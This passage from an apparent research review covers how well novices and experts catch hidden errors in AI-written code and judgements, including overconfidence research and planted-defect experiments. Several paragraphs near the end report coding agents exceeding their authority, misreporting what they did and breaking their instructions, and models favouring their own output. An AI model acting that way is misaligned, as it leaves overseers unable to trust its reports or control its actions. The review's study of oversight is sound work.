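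Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory to test, and people who post about AI online are not typical programmers. Their data from the software platform GitHub show no sign that reviewers have simply given up. The share of accepted AI-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the figure for human-written changes. The data don't show how carefully reviewers read the changes.

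Supervisors also need to know which work is AI's before they can treat it with more suspicion. In one study covered by *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, compared with about half by guessing. The study tested whether lecturers could spot authorship, not errors, but the result matters on projects where people and AI systems both contribute.

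### Signs in the work and signs of the worker

Some of an expert's cues should still work on an AI's output because they concern the work itself. A refund has to reduce what a member owes, and a hanging ceiling needs sound anchors, no matter who or what wrote the plan. Sloppy layout, hesitation and admissions of ignorance are useful cues because people tend to show them when they are careless or out of their depth, but an AI's output may not show the same signs.

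This distinction probably makes AI's fluency a bigger problem for novices than for experts. A homeowner who can't judge wiring can still notice whether the electrician is careful, tidy and willing to answer questions. A novice may have little else to go on, and these are the signs that AI is most likely to make unreliable. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which an AI can supply even when the answer is wrong.

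Experts can presumably learn new cues. The habits that *AIRA* describes are regular enough to look for, so Kahneman and Klein's first condition may hold for AI code. The second is more doubtful, because a programmer who reviews AI code every day sees many cases but gets little feedback on silent defects, and a new model may have different habits.

A supervisor also usually receives the AI's finished answer instead of working towards one, which can make trouble harder to notice. In a 2001 flight simulator study, airline pilots had to accept or reject recommendations from an automated system built for their own field. Despite their expertise, they often failed to detect recommendations that conflicted with safe operation, because they couldn't anticipate how these would affect the aircraft's later configuration. Klein and his co-workers suggest that people who receive a computer's assessment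 of a situation will be slower to notice early signs of trouble than people who assess it themselves. They did not test this, but if it's true, the engineer might do well to list what a ceiling plan needs before opening the AI's plan.

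## Why novices are confident about errors they have missed

People often feel sure when they are wrong, and a little experience can make this worse. The trainee nurse who turned up the heat in the incubator had an explanation for the baby's falling temperature and no obvious reason to feel unsure. A novice supervisor who gets help only when something feels wrong can therefore approve mistakes.

### Measuring confidence

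Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A perfectly calibrated person who is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers will get about 70 right, as Koch explains in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment. Researchers often measure calibration by asking people for answers and confidence ratings, then subtracting the share of right answers from the average confidence, so a positive result means overconfidence.

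| Question | Confidence | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge answers that people rated at 70% | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| In which season is the Earth closest to the sun? | 80% | 15% | +65 points |
| Is Africa mostly north or south of the equator? | 65% | 24% | +41 points |

The first row is a typical result, according to *Individual Differences in Thinking Styles and Overconfidence*, a thesis from 2002. The other two come from a talk by the psychologist David Dunning, published in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026). (The Earth is closest to the sun in the northern winter, and most of Africa is north of the equator.)

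To know which approvals to doubt, a supervisor has to feel less sure about flawed work than about sound work, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Someone who feels 93% sure about every approval is perfectly calibrated if 93% of the approved work is sound, but can't use that confidence to pick out the flawed work. One measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means the ratings don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

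### Why a missed error brings no doubt

The gym manager doesn't know the billing code should include a subtraction, so leaving it out doesn't lower their confidence in the code. That confidence must come from something else, perhaps a tidy summary.

Dunning thinks overconfidence comes mostly from ordinary thinking, not vanity. People know enough about the world to put together a reasonable answer to an unfamiliar question, and they mistake that answer for something they know. For example, most people say the Earth is closest to the sun in summer, presumably because summer is hot.

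Wrong answers can feel especially right when they come to mind quickly. Suppose a gym membership and a towel cost $110 together, and the membership costs $100 more than the towel. The towel costs $5, but the tempting answer is $10, which would make the total $120. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* describes four studies of such problems. In the first two, people who gave wrong answers were as confident as when they answered general-knowledge questions correctly. People who solved the problems were even more confident, so confidence did give some information about who was right. The other two studies traced the overconfidence to problems that bring a wrong answer to mind.

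People also tend to believe what they read. In research that Dunning describes, one group judged whether scientific statements such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat" were true, and another group judged their opposites. If people had no bias, the shares who called a statement and its opposite true should average 50%, but the average was usually well above that. In another experiment, people who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. If checking AI work is similar, expertise should raise the share of errors people catch more than it lowers the share of correct work they wrongly flag.

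### The beginner's bubble

*Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports the closest test of a novice learning from outcomes. In four of its six studies, people learned to classify cases from several uncertain signs, for example by diagnosing "zombie diseases" from symptoms. According to Park's *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*, each person judged 60 cases, estimated the chance that each answer was correct, and got feedback immediately after every answer.

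Beginners were slightly underconfident at first but became overconfident after a little practice. Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, citing the researchers' own magazine article, reports that they were initially right 55% of the time and thought they were right 50% of the time. After practicing, they were still right less than 60% of the time, but their confidence had risen to 73%.

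Confidence then stopped rising for a while (Park describes a dip) before climbing again, while accuracy improved gradually throughout. More feedback didn't close the gap between the two, and Park reports that it was still growing late in the experiment. The same pattern appeared in a version that paid people to estimate their own performance accurately.

Sanchez and Dunning traced the early surge in confidence to theories, many of them wrong, that people formed after just a few cases. Later cases cast doubt on these theories, which may be why confidence stopped rising for a time.

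A false theory can easily fit a few cases. Suppose the manager has seen five programs succeed or fail and looks back at ten yes-or-no signs, such as whether the summary was long. None of the signs is related to the result, and each is as likely to be present as absent. A given sign has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five results and the same chance of being their exact opposite, which would seem just as meaningful. The chance that at least one of the ten signs fits perfectly is therefore 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%. After ten programs, it falls to about 2%. Five results can thus easily convince the manager of a rule that has no predictive value, and this confidence will be hard to tell from real insight.

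Park adds that the confidence curves looked nearly the same in six versions of the experiment, even though people did better in some than in others. Confidence seemed to depend on how many cases people had seen, not how well they had judged them. If this applies to supervision, a manager may feel surer after 60 programs than after 10 even if they have learned nothing. But the curves are averages from similar tasks, and individuals may well have responded to their own results.

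Chess players seem to stay overconfident despite clear results. They learn the result of every game, and their ratings summarise those results, yet Dunning cites a study in which players thought their ratings understated their true ability by up to 180 points on average. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 180 points above an opponent should score about 74% against them, compared with 50% if their ratings were equal.

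### A few minutes of reading

The manager might try to prepare by reading an article about common faults in billing software. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) tested something similar with 86 students, who diagnosed hypothetical patients from symptoms that appeared in three stages. One group saw only the symptoms. Another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. In a second experiment, the same students could choose whether to see more symptoms.

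| Access to the sheet | Overconfidence at the last stage (first experiment) | Asked for more symptoms after the first stage (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +23 points | 60% |
| Five minutes beforehand | +37 points | 42% |
| Throughout | +3 points | 60% |

The students who had read the sheet for five minutes were the most overconfident and the least likely to ask for more information. In the first experiment, though, they were also 9 points less accurate than the students with no sheet, which accounts for more than half of the 16-point difference in overconfidence between the two groups across all stages. The second experiment is better evidence that brief reading inflates confidence, because the five-minute group was 12 points more overconfident than the group with no sheet even though the groups were about equally accurate. The comparison with the third group is weaker evidence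 about deep knowledge, because those students could look up the answer.

Even almost useless information can raise people's confidence. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, people became more confident that they could land a plane after watching a three-minute video of a pilot doing it.

The order of tasks may also affect confidence. In a 2026 study by Cate and colleagues, as summarised by the medical education site Omnicuris, people who learned easier material first remembered doing better and expected to do better in future. A manager who starts by checking door codes, where mistakes are obvious, might therefore become too confident about checking bills.

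### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

In 1999 Kruger and Dunning argued that the least skilled people are also especially bad at judging their own skill, because doing something well and judging how well you did it require the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar won't notice when they break it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites the best-known figure from their work, that students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. The top performers tended to underestimate themselves slightly.

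Critics reply that such a graph can appear even if skilled people are no better at judging themselves. Suppose everyone believes they are at the 65th percentile, regardless of their score. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate their rank by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is the 87.5th, will underestimate theirs by 22.5. Now suppose everyone has the same slight insight into their own rank, so that estimates still average 65 but rise by one point for every five points of true rank. The bottom quarter will still overestimate by 45 points, and the top quarter will underestimate by 15.

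The first factor is a general better-than-average effect, which raises everyone's estimate of their own performance. The second is regression to the mean. A student who usually beats 30% of the class might have a bad day and beat only 10%. If they guess 30%, they look overconfident, even though they know how good they usually are. Sorting students by a single score puts many unlucky ones in the bottom group and many lucky ones in the top group.

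Statistical artifacts have misled researchers studying overconfidence in children. In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues repeated an experiment in which highly overconfident children seemed to maintain their performance better during a memory task. They found the same pattern but traced it to regression to the mean and the way the experiment selected children.

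Some direct evidence also counts against the idea that unskilled people are especially bad at judging their own performance. Wikipedia's *Dunning–Kruger effect* describes studies from 2006 in which the best and worst performers differed little in how well they predicted their own standing on moderately difficult tasks. Dunning replies that other researchers have examined the effect using established corrections for the statistical problem. Large replications have also found the effect in tests of reasoning, but their size alone can't settle the dispute, because a statistical artefact would show up in a large sample too.

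Both sides can accept that people who do badly often think they did much better. They disagree about the cause, but the gap matters to a supervisor either way. The evidence for the beginner's bubble is stronger, because Sanchez and Dunning tracked the average confidence and accuracy of whole groups over time and didn't have to sort people by score.

### How confidence weakens feedback

Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues found in *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning* (2025) that confidence can change how much attention people pay to a failure. The next few failures may therefore not correct a false rule, which can then do more harm.

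In the first two experiments, each with 25 people in the final sample, participants learned which of two pictures required a left click and which a right click. After each click they saw a smiling or a displeased face. The face was misleading 25% of the time, and participants knew this. They then rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. After 16 trials they started again with new pictures.

People's accuracy levelled off about four trials before their confidence did. After that, when participants gave a right answer but saw a displeased face anyway, their confidence fell less in the later trials, when they were surer of themselves. In the second experiment, participants' brain activity also showed weaker responses to feedback when they were more confident.

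Some of this is good reasoning, since a person with strong evidence for a rule shouldn't abandon it after one bad result. But the participants trusted the feedback less than they should have. Their answers and ratings best fitted a model in which people treated it as 60% reliable instead of 75%, and they discounted it more as each round went on.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how much underrating the reliability of feedback slows learning. Someone who is 90% sure of a rule puts the odds at 9 to 1 in its favour. A failure reported by a source that is right 75% of the time should divide those odds by 3 (0.75 / 0.25), so two failures in a row make them even. If the person treats the source as 60% reliable, each failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and after five failures they still think the rule is more likely right than wrong. A manager who hears about one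 failure every few months could keep a false rule for more than a year.

That last step goes beyond the experiment. By the later trials, participants were right more than 90% of the time, and the feedback they discounted was misleading, so ignoring it did them little harm. This is why Ben Yehuda and colleagues see discounting such feedback as a useful feature of learning. It becomes a problem when the learner's confidence is unjustified. That is a real danger for the manager, because silent defects look like successes and rejected programs produce no results.

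Confidence also affects whether people look for feedback. In a third experiment, participants could pay for more feedback, and their choices followed their confidence rather than their accuracy. The students with five minutes of medical reading behaved similarly when they turned down further symptoms. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* found that people whose confidence tracked their errors more closely improved faster, but this is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that training people's calibration would make them learn faster.

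### Experts are overconfident too

Experts can also be confident and wrong. The People's Pharmacy describes a study in which internists were right 55% of the time on two easier cases and less than 6% of the time on two harder ones, yet remained surprisingly confident about the harder ones. Hong and colleagues recount an experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians received information about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

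Expertise in one field can also make people confident in a neighbouring one. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians judged 12 claims about vaccine effectiveness and *p*-values (a measure of statistical evidence). Those who got seven right had an average confidence of about 80 out of 100. A structural engineer could be similarly overconfident about the software that calculates the load on a ceiling.

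Experts still tend to be less overconfident than novices. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Yuhan Han and Dunning found this on average when they quizzed experts and non-experts on climate science, psychological statistics and investment. But the experts may not have been better at sensing their own errors. If two people are both 80% confident, and one is right 75% of the time and the other 50%, the first is less overconfident simply because they know more. An expert's feeling of certainty is therefore not much safer to rely on than a novice's. Kahneman and Klein reached a similar conclusion about subjective experience in general.

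### Self-assessment with AI

Before AI, novices had at least one clue to their own limits, because their work usually looked like a novice's. Koch argues that AI removes this clue. People can now produce work that looks expert without understanding it, and may judge themselves by how it looks.

In 2023, Perry and colleagues found that people who used an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than today's coding agents, so the experiment is now more useful as a warning about users' overconfidence than as a measure of how secure AI code is.

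In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured the gap more directly. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants got about 13 right, three more than a comparison population without AI, but thought they had got about 17. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which included a group without AI and paid participants for judging themselves accurately.

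Without AI, low scorers on these problems overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, but PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that both groups overestimated themselves by similar amounts when they used AI. People working with the AI scored lower than the AI alone, because they sometimes accepted its wrong answers or overrode its right ones.

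Participants who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, and its size may have changed because the study used a model from May 2024. Still, novice supervisors have little reason to think that learning how AI works will help them recognize when they have missed an error.

Two of the studies in Koch's review suggest how AI raises confidence. In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and that the effect lasted after the AI was removed. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) adds that quick, fluent answers remove the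 sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially novices.

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether using AI makes people overconfident. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and found that their confidence grew while their performance got worse, with a widening gap on complex problems. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, learners underestimated their scores on a six-question test. Those who had used AI without any special feedback or rewards underestimated by an average of 0.53 questions, and those without AI by 0.93. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, and their sensitivity scores were also similar, at 70% and 75%. So using AI doesn't always make people overconfident, at least about what they have learned themselves.

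People can also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%, with no clear saving in time or effort. A manager who believes they check most programs themselves may actually be asking the AI whether its work is sound.

Overconfidence sometimes leads people to reject good advice rather than approve too much. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance relied on an AI less than others did, which made them less accurate. In a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals, which Koch also reviews, Lee and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. Self-confidence may therefore make a supervisor look harder at the work.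 But if the gym manager can't evaluate the programs, they may reject more sound ones without catching any more flawed ones.

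## Experiments on who catches hidden errors in AI work

To measure how many hidden errors people catch, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant some. Dissanayake and colleagues did this in an experiment that resembled the gym manager's situation. Halfway through, they showed participants the results of their work, so the experiment is also a small test of outcome feedback.

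### Six programs with hidden defects

Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's programs was correct, one had a silent defect, and one failed visibly, meaning that it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read the code, change it, try it on their own examples and ask the agent about it, but they couldn't move on until their program passed the checks. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

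Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In another four cases they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it, so the catch rate was 45% if noticing is enough. The results varied enormously from task to task:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
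| Order a waiting list | If a member asks twice, keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Report the state of each machine | If a machine reports twice, keeps the reading listed first instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members off the list for their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

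The refund defect was the easiest of the six to catch, so the gym manager's billing program is a fairly kind example.

Only one person in 12 caught the defect in the timetable program, although it is simple. Suppose a spin class runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and a yoga class follows in the same room from 10:00 to 11:00. The program should keep them separate because they don't overlap, but it would show a single booking from 9:00 to 11:00. It should merge two classes only if the later one starts before the earlier one ends (`next_start < current_end`). The agent had written `next_start <= current_end`, which also merges them if one starts exactly when the other ends.

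Most tests would miss this error because the program gives the wrong answer only when the yoga class starts at exactly 10:00. It correctly merges the classes if yoga starts at 9:30, since they overlap, and correctly keeps them apart if yoga starts at 10:30.

A gym manager could run that test without knowing any Python, and would know that back-to-back classes don't clash. But the manager would have to think of trying it, and nearly everyone in the experiment either didn't try it or didn't see what it meant, even though the participants could read the code.

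### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the agent's work more than the experiment required. In 23 of those 65, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

In 40 cases, participants tested something that could plausibly go wrong in that particular task, and in 35 of them they produced evidence of the defect. After that they usually succeeded. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed the remaining two defects without a targeted test.)

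The biggest difficulty was thinking of the right thing to test. This fits Brehmer's argument that people have to think of a possible rule before any result can count for or against it. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior" and tested it. Another participant saw the checks pass and assumed the solution was correct. Misreading the evidence was a smaller problem, with only five cases, but it might be a bigger one for people who know less about programming.

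Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of missed defects. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in place. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not necessarily check more.

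This suggests that a supervisor should ask "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" instead of "Am I sure?" But participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, and finding and fixing a defect may itself make someone feel thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

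### Programming skill

Beginners fixed the silent defect in 16.7% of cases (2 of 12), intermediate programmers in 39.1% and advanced programmers in 57.1% (8 of 14). The trend is barely statistically significant. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each. If each case is independent, the results are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 48% for beginners and from 29% to 82% for advanced programmers.

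Experience with AI agents was not linked to success. Since frequent users have presumably seen many results, this suggests that delegating a lot of work is not enough by itself to make a manager a good supervisor.

The beginners also knew some Python, and had completed a practice problem confirming that they could read and write simple scripts. Someone who knows no Python would probably do worse on most of the tasks, though perhaps not on billing, where the test that reveals the defect requires only an idea of what a refund is. Even the advanced programmers left three in seven silent defects in place, although they were working on short programs with a brief in front of them. An expert's approval of a much larger program may therefore not be very reliable either.

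### After seeing the results

Between the two rounds, participants saw the results for their first three programs. They then fixed 51.4% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. The paper also traces how far they got each time:

| How far participants got | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required ones | 92% | 91% |
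| Tested a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Participants' checks were more successful in the second round, but not more frequent. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found significant increases in recognising and fixing defects. The increases in targeted tests and in revealing evidence could be due to chance.

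This appears to be the best evidence so far that outcome feedback can teach people to catch errors in AI work. The gain is large, and one participant gave a plausible explanation for it. They had expected to pass all three tasks, and failing one "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly.

But every participant saw the results, so there was no control group. People may have improved because they got used to the interface and this type of task. In the cue-learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, even groups that received no feedback improved with practice. The waiting-list program and the machine program also had similar defects. Both keep whichever entry comes first in the list instead of comparing times, so a person who had worked out one defect could more easily spot the other.

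Participants may also have learned more about the experiment than about code. Every round contained one silent defect in three programs, in the same position as before. Someone who knows there is a defect has good reason to keep looking until they find it, but a manager whose AI is right nine times out of ten would waste a lot of time that way.

If the results mainly made people more suspicious, false alarms should have risen too. The paper doesn't report how often participants wrongly changed a correct program, so it can't show whether they got better at telling sound code from flawed code. There is a hint that they did, because when they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. But more suspicion could also explain this improvement, since a suspicious person would look harder at an odd result.

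Participants' confidence hardly changed between rounds. On tasks with a silent defect, it averaged 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. In the second-round cases where they missed the defect, it still averaged 3.94. Learning that they had handed over faulty work apparently did not make them much less confident in the next piece.

Participants also got much better feedback than the manager can expect, because they learned within the session that a program had failed, even when its defect was silent. In a real gym, the timetable program might hide the gap between two classes for months before anyone mentioned it.

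### After a visible failure

A visible failure is the outcome feedback a novice is most likely to get, because nobody has to look for it. Dissanayake and colleagues expected such a failure to make people more careful on the next task.

Overall it made no difference. Participants fixed 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after. But the timing seemed to matter. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct program came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9.1%). (Together these make 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the paper's figures must be out by a single case.)

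The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more attentive and that one success is enough to make them inattentive again. That fits what regular AI users told them in earlier interviews. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

This explanation doesn't fully fit the figures, though. Participants fell far below the 39% they managed before any failure in that round, when they should have returned to roughly that level if the effect of the failure had simply worn off. Perhaps a success after a failure is especially reassuring because the problem seems to have gone away. But the 11 cases came from six people, and a few weak programmers among them could have produced the same result. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

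This effect would matter a good deal if it were real. If an AI's work is sound 90% of the time and its failures are unrelated to each other, nine out of ten flawed programs will come straight after a sound one, which is when participants did worst.

### Experts checking an AI's judgements

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's judgements of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. These experts then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

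The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. These rates are close to those of the supervisor in the first section's table who caught 40% of flaws, which reduced the flawed share of approved work only from 10% to 6.9%.

Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

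The experts seldom revised their own scores, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%). Dong and colleagues conclude that noticing a problem doesn't necessarily lead people to act on it. But the experts had already scored every video themselves, so the right response to a bad AI score was usually to leave their own score unchanged. The low revision rate is more concerning where the AI was right and the expert had been wrong.

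The experts knew about teaching, but not necessarily about the subject of each video. The researchers excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge, so the 44% applies to errors that a viewer could confirm from the video itself.

In one case, watching the video wasn't enough to reveal a real error. The video, on biology, said that DNA is copied during the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it is actually copied before meiosis begins. The AI judge noticed the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge. One case isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, but the experts were in much the same position as the gym manager, with good general judgement but no way to recognise the mistake.

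The study had no novice group, so it can't show how much the experts' teaching experience helped. One researcher also set the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments. This probably didn't affect the main result much, because the experts distinguished planted errors from correct scores almost equally well when the correct scores were set in four other ways, all based on the experts' own ratings.

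### Developers who oversee agents at work

People in an experiment know that someone is watching how they check. To learn what happens in ordinary work, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, most of them very experienced programmers. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now.

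Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They told it what it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards, many skimmed the code, treated passing tests as proof that it was correct, or assumed the agent had faithfully followed a good plan.

Some were far stricter when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because other people would rely on that person to know exactly how it worked. Checking a prototype less carefully may be sensible, since a failure there does little harm.

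The developers were less able to choose how strict to be when they didn't know the technology. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". Another, using an unfamiliar software library, said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Although both were experienced programmers, they were close to being novice supervisors in those moments. Since an agent can write in any common language, people may be in this position more often than when they had to write the code themselves.

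In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts, such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting what it had done, and asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who only found it plausible did.

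That last result could mean that seeing a failure teaches people to recognise it, which would support learning from outcomes. But people who find a failure easy to spot will also tend to report it more, because those who miss it will say they have never experienced it. The study also recorded opinions and did not test whether anyone could detect the failures.

### Security flaws in code that people left to the agent

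*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public software projects. It was first released in April 2026 and had more than tripled by September, when the researchers calculated the figures below. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project, a practice known as vibe coding.

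The researchers ran a program that searches code for known types of security flaw, and counted the flaws that each change added or removed:

| Who wrote the code | Flaws added per 1,000 lines | Flaws removed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Almost entirely the agent | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Code that people left almost entirely to the agent introduced nearly four times as many flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. Code that people and the agent wrote together had a rate much closer to the human-only figure, possibly because people who write part of the code understand the rest well enough to catch its flaws.

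This evidence is observational, so other explanations are possible. People chose how much to leave to the agent, and they may have chosen differently for a weekend project than for software that handles payments. The study also didn't measure how skilled they were. The flaws also varied in seriousness. In a third of them, a project's automated scripts referred to outside code by a label that the code's owner could later attach to different code.

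The sizes of the changes may also skew the comparison. Across all the code, the rate was 0.13 flaws per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate, so the vibe-coded changes can have contained only a few per cent of the lines. The human-only changes must have been much bigger in total. If some of them consisted of bulk material such as imported data files, their rate per line would look low no matter how carefully people had checked them.

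Developers who left the coding to the agent corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their requests, much the same as other developers. They kept 65% of what it wrote, compared with 56% when developers shared the coding with it. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the agent did better work or that people checked it less closely. People can only complain about what they notice, so they can complain often and still miss many silent defects.

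### When experts grade the finished work

Automatic scores can miss faults that an expert would see. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch's staff instead judged AI models by the standards they apply to human work. The first round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

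*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when staff graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A manager choosing between them from the index would not have known about this difference.

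The faults were often matters of judgement. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Work can have all these faults without containing a false sentence or failing a test. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a reason for the gym manager not to rely on an AI's opinion of its own plan.

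*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't find the answers online, and had the papers' original authors review the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The researchers also read the full records of the agents' work and found cases where the agents had broken their instructions.

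Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and an author may judge an answer to their own question harshly if it differs from theirs. But *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger sample, in which expert reviewers identified critical failures in 72% of 100 social science projects that AI agents had carried out without human approval at any stage.

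These assessments show that experts can find serious faults in finished work that looks respectable. They don't show that novices would have missed the same faults, because no novices graded the work. Some of the faults probably took no expertise to find, since anyone who read the record might notice that an agent had ignored an instruction. To measure what expertise adds, someone would have to give the same outputs to experts and novices and compare their catch rates and false alarm rates.

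### What a proper test of learning from outcomes would need

None of the studies in this section trains novices on outcomes alone over a long period and then compares them with experts. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest, but its participants saw only one set of results before they were given one more silent defect.

A comparison group without feedback would be the most useful addition. Suppose people who saw their results fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, as in the experiment, while people who didn't stayed at 28%. With one defect per person, the study would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If practice alone raised the group without feedback to 40%, the study would need about 300 in each group.

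Giving each person more cases would help and be closer to real supervision. If one program in ten had a silent defect, a novice would have to review about 200 programs to encounter 20 defects. At six minutes per program, roughly what participants spent when they missed a defect, that would take 20 hours, which is demanding but possible.

The sound programs would matter as much as the flawed ones, because they are needed to measure the false alarm rate. Experts would need to judge the same programs. Ideally, another group of novices would hear only about failures that a real user would have noticed and reported, and their results would be the most relevant to the gym manager.

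## What happens when an AI is trained on the novice's approval

In the experiments so far, the AI's errors didn't depend on how people had judged its earlier work. They can when a developer trains an AI on people's approval. One gym manager's ratings are unlikely to change a model, but a company that pools ratings from millions of users may be training its next model on the judgements of people who, like the manager, couldn't spot every error.

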